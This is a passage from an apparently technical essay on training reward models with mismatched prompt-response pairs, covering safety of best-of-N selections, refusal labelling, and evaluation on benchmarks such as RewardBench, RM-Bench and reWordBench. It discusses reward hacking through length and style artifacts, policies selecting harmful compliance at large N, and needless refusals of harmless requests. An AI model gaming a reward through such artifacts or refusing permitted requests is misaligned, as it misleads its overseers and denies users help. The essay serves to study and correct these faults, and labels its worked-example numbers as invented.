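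Srivastava and colleagues also measured safety in the responses that reward models select. Gemma-2-9b-it wrote N responses to each prompt in WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, and a pairwise reward model picked one. A classifier then counted how often the selected response complied with a harmful request and how often it refused a harmless one. Lower is better for both:

| N | Harmful requests: ordinary | RRM | Crome | Harmless requests refused: ordinary | RRM | Crome |
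|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 6.0% |

RRM and the ordinary model differ by at most half a point, so there is no sign that RRM's pairs made the selected responses less safe. However, the ordinary model had little preference for safe responses that those pairs could have weakened. The more responses it could choose from, the more often it chose a harmful one, probably because it was trained on UltraFeedback, which consists mainly of general instructions. A better test would use training data with many safety pairs.

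Crome did better on harmful requests even though its training data includes many ties between an accurate response and a less accurate rewrite. The data also includes those two responses under the original question, with the accurate one as the winner. This suggests that ties do little damage if other pairs train the model strongly enough to reward the quality.

### Keeping some of the prompt-free reward

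Mao and colleagues describe the prompt-free reward as an overall evaluation of the response, which seems useful, but they want the prompt-free gap to be close to zero because a strong preference formed without the prompt looks like prejudice to them. Sometimes it is, but preferring coherent text to gibberish under every prompt isn't prejudice.

The mathematics reward models that Xu and colleagues tested kept most of their value in best-of-N without the question, which shows how useful information that does not depend on the prompt can be. The models relied on the reasoning, since cutting a solution down to its final answer changed the scores more than any other cut.

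A penalty that applies whatever the prompt may also be more reliable on unfamiliar prompts. If a reward model penalizes instructions for making chlorine gas only when they answer the kinds of question it saw in training, a question worded in a new way could avoid the penalty.

One defense of labeling two irrelevant responses as tied is that an off-topic response is useless however polished it is. Best-of-N and DPO mostly compare responses that address the prompt, so the tie loses no important information. This defense is convincing for fluency and style, but less so for danger and falsehood, because an irrelevant response can still injure or mislead someone. It also depends on the tie affecting only irrelevant responses, in which case it can't remove the length bias from relevant ones. Anyone who relies on the ties to correct length bias has to either accept some risk to safety and truth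 or change the labels.

### Refusals

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" suits almost any harmful request, even if it was written for a particular prompt. Suppose one user asks how to read a partner's messages in secret and another asks how to forge a doctor's note. In both triples, the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies. If the triples are in the same row, the refusal to forge a note counts as mismatched under the prompt about messages, so the recipe labels the spying instructions as better than that refusal. This is worse than the drain example because the response labeled worse is the right answer.

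Such pairs are rare in a large mixture. PKU-SafeRLHF supplies about 3% of Liu and colleagues' source pairs, so only about 7% of the rows that begin with one of its prompts would contain another of its triples. Shuffling within each dataset makes mismatches harder to spot, but it would raise that share to 100% for PKU-SafeRLHF. Safety data should therefore be an exception to within-dataset shuffling.

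Even when the labels are right, non-contextual pairs favor specific responses over refusals. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally common prompts, a refusal that suits 100 of them would get a reward of 2.3, while a harmful answer that suits only one would get 6.9. A reward model trained on these pairs alone would prefer the harmful answer with a probability of 0.99, so the original safety pairs have to overcome this preference.

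Lu and colleagues ran into the same problem with CARP. They point out that the literal intention behind a harmful prompt is harmful, so a good response has to depart from it. On 100 safety pairs, their decoder rated the chosen response as the better fit for the prompt only 46 times, and two other versions of the decoder did so 41 and 43 times. This is consistent with refusals looking off-topic, but 100 pairs are too few to be sure.

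Refusals are useful as losing responses to harmless prompts. Under the egg question, for example, a pair in which a refusal loses to "Ten minutes, counted from when the water boils..." discourages needless refusals. But if refusals always lost in the added pairs, the reward model could learn to score them low under every prompt. Each such pair therefore needs a counterpart in which the refusal wins under the harmful prompt it came from, for example against the egg response.

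More specific refusals would reduce the problem at its source. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares models trained to refuse outright with models trained to give the most useful answer that is still safe, such as a caution with a safe alternative. The second group was safer on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses, and about as safe on other prompts. If an answer explains why secretly reading a partner's messages is a bad idea and suggests how to raise the worry with them, it clearly belongs to its own prompt, so the recipe would rarely mislabel it.

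### Choosing which pairs to add

Liu and colleagues propose two remedies but leave both to future work. The first is to score responses with a safety model and remove pairs whose chosen response scores low. This would remove dangerous winners but not dangerous ties, which have no chosen response. The second is to have a language model check the labels against written rules, as in Constitutional AI, which trains models on AI judgments guided by a list of principles. This could correct both kinds of pair. The suggested rules cover safety, factuality and style, but a style rule could bring back the artifacts that the pairs are meant to remove.

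The following procedure combines these remedies with the points above. No experiment has tested it as a whole.

1. Leave safety datasets out of the shuffle, apart from the balanced refusal pairs, and keep their original pairs. In Liu and colleagues' mixture this would cost only about 3% of the additions. The safety pairs would still shrink from about 3% of the training data to 1%, so they need repeating or extra weight.
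2. Score every remaining response for safety twice, once with its own prompt and once alone. "Yes, double the dose" can be dangerous as an answer but means little by itself.
3. Drop non-contextual pairs whose winner is unsafe as an answer to its prompt. If only one response in a neutral pair is dangerous by itself, label the other one as the winner.
4. Where chosen and rejected responses differ mainly in truth or validity, as in mathematics, code and factual questions, use only non-contextual pairs, and build them only from chosen responses. This avoids ties between true and false answers, and false answers never win.
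5. Keep neutral pairs for open-ended chat, where the responses differ mainly in style and detail.
6. Give a quality its own score if no amount of helpfulness should make up for its absence.

Safety is the clearest case for a separate score. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trained a policy with a harmfulness score on harmful prompts and a general preference reward model on harmless and ambiguous ones. This gave a better trade-off between safety and refusals than using the preference model for every prompt. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also divides the prompts, and uses a second reward model to discourage refusals of harmless ones. If the prompts are divided this way, a reward model trained on mismatched responses could be used mainly to score helpfulness, and errors in its safety labels would matter less. However, someone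 has to sort the prompts, and a harmful request that looks harmless would get the wrong reward.

The case for a separate correctness score is weaker in mathematics. Liu and colleagues suggest rewarding mathematical responses by checking their answers against a key, but *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training with a strong preference reward model achieved most of the gain from using a rule-based checker. The reward model raised accuracy on MATH500 by 7.2 points, compared with 8.2 for the checker, and both raised it by 12.1 on another mathematics benchmark. Results were consistently a few points worse with the reward model only on code, so a separate correctness score is most likely to be worthwhile for code.

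## Checking the trained reward model

Almost any reward model trained on mismatched responses will get better at telling which response belongs to a prompt. Its trainer also needs to know whether it still rewards length, bold type and other artifacts in responses that do answer the prompt. The usual benchmarks measure this poorly because many of their pairs test only for off-topic answers. It is better to break their scores down by subset and add tests in which both responses are on topic.

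### What Chat Hard contains

RRM's most consistent gain was on Chat Hard, a category of the RewardBench benchmark. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, took 37 of its 456 pairs from MT-Bench and the other 419 from LLMBar, which they included in full. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar to test language models that act as judges, and describe it in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. The last two columns give the accuracy of two reward models.

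| Subset | Pairs | Rejected response | Starling-RM-34B | Tulu-2-DPO-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | A slightly lower-rated answer to the prompt | 91.9% | 70.3% |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | An answer from existing preference data that follows the prompt less well | 91.0% | 75.0% |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | An answer to a similar prompt from the same dataset | 31.3% | 71.6% |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar prompt written by GPT-4 | 39.1% | 25.0% |
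| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's deliberately unhelpful or incorrect answer to the prompt | 76.6% | 51.1% |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | A misleading answer constructed by hand | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| All of Chat Hard | 456 | | 57.2% | 58.3% |

The Neighbor pairs closely resemble RRM's training data. A fairly weak model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, answers the original prompt, while a person or a stronger model answers a similar one. Zeng and colleagues then collected eight verdicts from judges based on ChatGPT and discarded the pair if most of them were correct. Each remaining pair contains a plain answer to the right prompt and an impressive answer to the wrong one, and RRM's filter selects non-contextual pairs of the same kind. The main difference is that RRM's mismatched responses come from random prompts rather than similar ones.

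Neighbor and GPTInst make up 226 of the 456 Chat Hard pairs. A gain of 28 points on these two subsets, with no change elsewhere, would raise the Chat Hard score by 14 points, RRM's entire gain in the original experiment. Liu and colleagues' results table gives only the category score, so it doesn't show whether the gain came only from these two subsets.

Models with similar overall category scores can differ widely on Neighbor. The two models in the table are about a point apart overall but 40 points apart on Neighbor. Another model, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, scores 83.6% on Neighbor but only 57.3% on RewardBench's ordinary Chat category, where the better answer is usually obvious. Spotting an answer to the wrong prompt is evidently a separate skill from choosing between two answers to the right one.

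A trainer should therefore report all six subsets. Gains on MT-Bench Hard and GPTOut are more informative because their rejected responses address the actual prompt, but these subsets are so small that each score has a standard error of around 7 points. The room for improvement on Chat Hard as a whole is also shrinking, since *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 89.7%, or about 47 errors.

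### Focus in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) applies the LLMBar idea in a category called Focus. It has 495 prompts, each with one ordinary answer and three off-topic ones. A language model makes small changes to the prompt, and other models answer the changed versions to produce the off-topic answers. The reward model must score the ordinary answer highest of the four, so guessing gives 25%.

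Focus was already nearly solved in 2025, when URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scored 97.6%. Much larger general models used as judges scored well below that, such as GPT-4.1 with 73.4%. Scores for the whole benchmark have since risen, from a best of 77.2 in Malik and colleagues' table to 85.0 in *Skill-RM* (2026).

A high Focus score can come from the choice of preference data. When Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu 8B model on Skywork's preference data instead of Tulu's, its score for spotting off-topic answers (Focus) rose from 71.3% to 93.7%, a larger gain than RRM's. Its score for spotting false answers (Factuality) fell from 74.3% to 62.9%.

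Focus scores are also relatively weak predictors of best-of-N performance. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt and compared the results with the models' benchmark scores. The correlation was 0.87 for the overall score. Factuality had the strongest correlation of any category, and Focus had one of the weaker ones, which they explain by noting that none of their tasks tests that skill directly.

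The Ties category deserves more attention from anyone who trains with neutral pairs. Its 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each have several correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. This tests for arbitrary preferences between on-topic responses, although the answers differ more in content than in style.

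### Style against correctness

RM-Bench tests directly whether style can outweigh substance when both responses are on topic. To build it, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, collected correct and incorrect responses to 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety. In chat, GPT-4o wrote the correct response and the researchers had errors inserted into a copy. GPT-4o also produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with markdown formatting. Every prompt therefore gives nine comparisons. These are the accuracies of one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, in chat:

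| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Correct, detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Correct, with markdown | 100% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

The average of the three cells below the diagonal is the easy accuracy, here 93%. These comparisons are easy because the correct response also has the more elaborate style. The diagonal gives the normal accuracy, 72%. The cells above it give the hard accuracy, which is only 19%, so this model usually prefers the wrong answer when it is longer and more elaborate.

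If training removes a style bias and changes nothing else, hard accuracy should rise, easy accuracy should fall, and normal accuracy should stay about the same. If all three rise, the model has probably become better at finding errors. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is therefore more useful here than the average. It was 42 points for the best model in the original comparison, and about 22 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, based on the scores in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

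Even on the diagonal, the responses aren't perfectly matched for length. In chat, the detailed wrong responses average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351. A rule that always picks the longer response is therefore worth running on the same pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), on debiasing reward models, includes a length-only baseline.

### Changes that should not matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, such as paraphrasing the text, introducing typos or putting quotation marks around it. Most of these changes apply equally to both responses, so they test whether the reward model's ranking stays the same when the wording changes. A reward model with a fixed bonus for length could pass many of these tests.

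One of the changes does target an artifact, and it's in RewardBench itself. In every mathematics pair, the correct solution has its final answer in a box, while the incorrect one has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Mathematics counts for half of the Reasoning score, so a reward model that stops favouring boxed answers could score lower on Reasoning even though it has improved. This may partly explain RRM's lower Reasoning score in the original experiments.

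The trainer should also break down reWordBench results by category, because the rejected response in an altered Chat Hard pair is usually still off-topic. The report should give accuracy both before and after the alterations, since a model can show a smaller drop just because its accuracy was lower to begin with.

### Length pairs and planted phrases

Two more test sets can come from the trainer's own held-out data. The first consists of pairs of on-topic responses whose lengths are within about 10% of each other and on which human judges clearly agree. The model can't use length to pick the better response in these pairs, so if it scores lower than the ordinary reward model, training has damaged its ability to judge quality.

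The second set holds quality fixed and varies length. A person or a language model writes a longer version of an answer without adding anything useful, and several people check that both versions would serve the user equally well. An unbiased reward model should prefer the longer version about half the time, or a little less, because padding wastes the reader's time. With 200 pairs, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is precise enough to detect a serious bias.

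A planted phrase makes an even cleaner test because it adds nothing to a response's quality. Liu and colleagues planted the phrase only in chosen responses, which creates a strong bias. A weaker bias would be harder to remove. If the phrase opens 12% of chosen responses and 8% of rejected ones, the response with the phrase wins 61% of the pairs in which only one has it. A reward model relying on the phrase alone would learn a reward gap of 0.45 between responses with and without it, which is too small on its own for RRM's filter to detect.

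After training, the trainer scores held-out responses with and without the phrase, first under their own prompts and then under unrelated ones. A model that no longer rewards the phrase gives both versions nearly the same score in either case. Much like the length-on-topic model described earlier, a model could give the phrase a bonus only under the response's own prompt. A pairwise ranking model can compare the two versions directly, in both orders.

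### Prompt swaps and large N

Random prompt swaps tell us little at this stage, because ordinary reward models already detect most of them and training on neutral pairs pushes the reward gap on these swaps towards zero. Similar prompts with opposite right answers, like the questions about firm and runny yolks, are much more informative.

The trainer has to set aside the test prompts and their near-duplicates before shuffling. The recipe uses each response in several rows, so splitting the data afterwards would leave many test responses in the training set.

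Best-of-N can expose artifacts that nobody thought to test for. Srivastava and colleagues point out that rare artifacts tend to appear at large N. A flaw found in 2% of responses appears at least once in 8% of sets of 4, 73% of sets of 64 and 99% of sets of 256. If a reward model gives high scores to responses with that flaw, tests at small N will mostly miss it.

The policy generates 256 responses to each prompt, and the trainer takes each reward model's top-scoring response from the first N, for N = 4, 16, 64 and 256. Because both models score the same responses, any difference in the selections comes from the reward models. The trainer records the length and formatting of the selected responses at each N and has people rate them without knowing which model selected them. If length keeps increasing after quality has levelled off, the length bias is still there. Someone should also read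 a few dozen of the responses selected at N = 256.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented. They describe a reward model trained on mismatched responses and an ordinary one trained from the same language model.

| Test | Ordinary | New |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the matched response to a random mismatched one | 95% | 99% |
| Chat Hard | 60% | 72% |
| Neighbor and GPTInst only | 45% | 69% |
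| The other four Chat Hard subsets | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy on length-matched, on-topic pairs | 74% | 74% |
| RM-Bench hard accuracy | 45% | 46% |
| Prefers the longer of two equally irrelevant responses | 71% | 52% |
| Prefers the longer of two equally good, on-topic responses | 72% | 70% |

The improvements in the first two rows are narrower than they look. The whole gain on Chat Hard comes from the subsets where the rejected responses are off-topic, and the length bias has disappeared only for irrelevant responses. The reward model has learned to spot off-topic answers, but it would still push a policy towards longer answers.

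The 70% also understates the problem. Suppose 64 equally good responses are half long and half short. The rewards in the two groups follow bell curves of the same width, with the long group's curve shifted up just enough to produce the 70%. Best-of-64 then selects a long response about 86% of the time.

More random mismatches won't help this trainer, since the model already ranks 99% of them correctly. The remaining bias is in on-topic comparisons, so the new training data should be on topic. The trainer could add ties between long and short answers with the same content, or resample the original pairs so that longer responses win only half of them. Resampling takes less work but corrects only the length bias.

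Other patterns of results call for other changes:

| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No gain on Neighbor or on similar prompts | The mismatches were too easy, or many labels were wrong | Use closer mismatches and check a sample of the labels by hand |
| The length bias reverses, and shorter answers win most on-topic ties | The filter kept too many pairs with short winners | Balance lengths after filtering |
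| The length bias is gone, but accuracy falls on length-matched pairs, facts or safety | The added pairs weakened real preferences | Remove the harmful ties and give the original pairs more weight |
| On-topic tests look good, but selected responses get stranger as N grows | The model rewards an artifact that the tests don't cover | Identify it from the selected responses, then build pairs that isolate it |
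| On-topic bias is small, quality holds up, and large N reveals nothing new | The correction carried over to on-topic responses | Train a policy, and repeat the tests on its responses as they change |

### Controls for a convincing experiment

Passing these tests is enough to justify using the reward model. It takes more work to show that the mismatched responses caused the improvement, mainly because adding them also makes the training set larger.

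Wu and colleagues trained one reward model to give each response and its paraphrase similar scores, and another that used the same paraphrases only as extra examples. Altering the pairs in Chat Hard lowered accuracy by 16.6 points for the standard model, 12.9 for the model with extra examples, and 8.7 for the model trained for similar scores. Extra data alone therefore produced almost half of the improvement.

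The controls suggested earlier for the original experiments apply here too: equal numbers of training pairs, randomly picked additions, length-balanced original pairs and several training runs. If there aren't enough ordinary pairs to match the size of the new data, repeating the originals at least equalizes the number of updates. A second pass needn't hurt, since eight of the 18 best reward models in one of Malik and colleagues' comparisons had trained for two. A convincing experiment would also need:

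- Versions with only non-contextual pairs, only neutral pairs and both, all with the same number of additions.
- A length-only rule and a classifier that never sees the prompt, run on every test set.
- The same starting language model for every reward model, and the same policy. In Malik and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy.
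- Equal effort spent on tuning the settings of each reward model.
- Human judges for the final responses.
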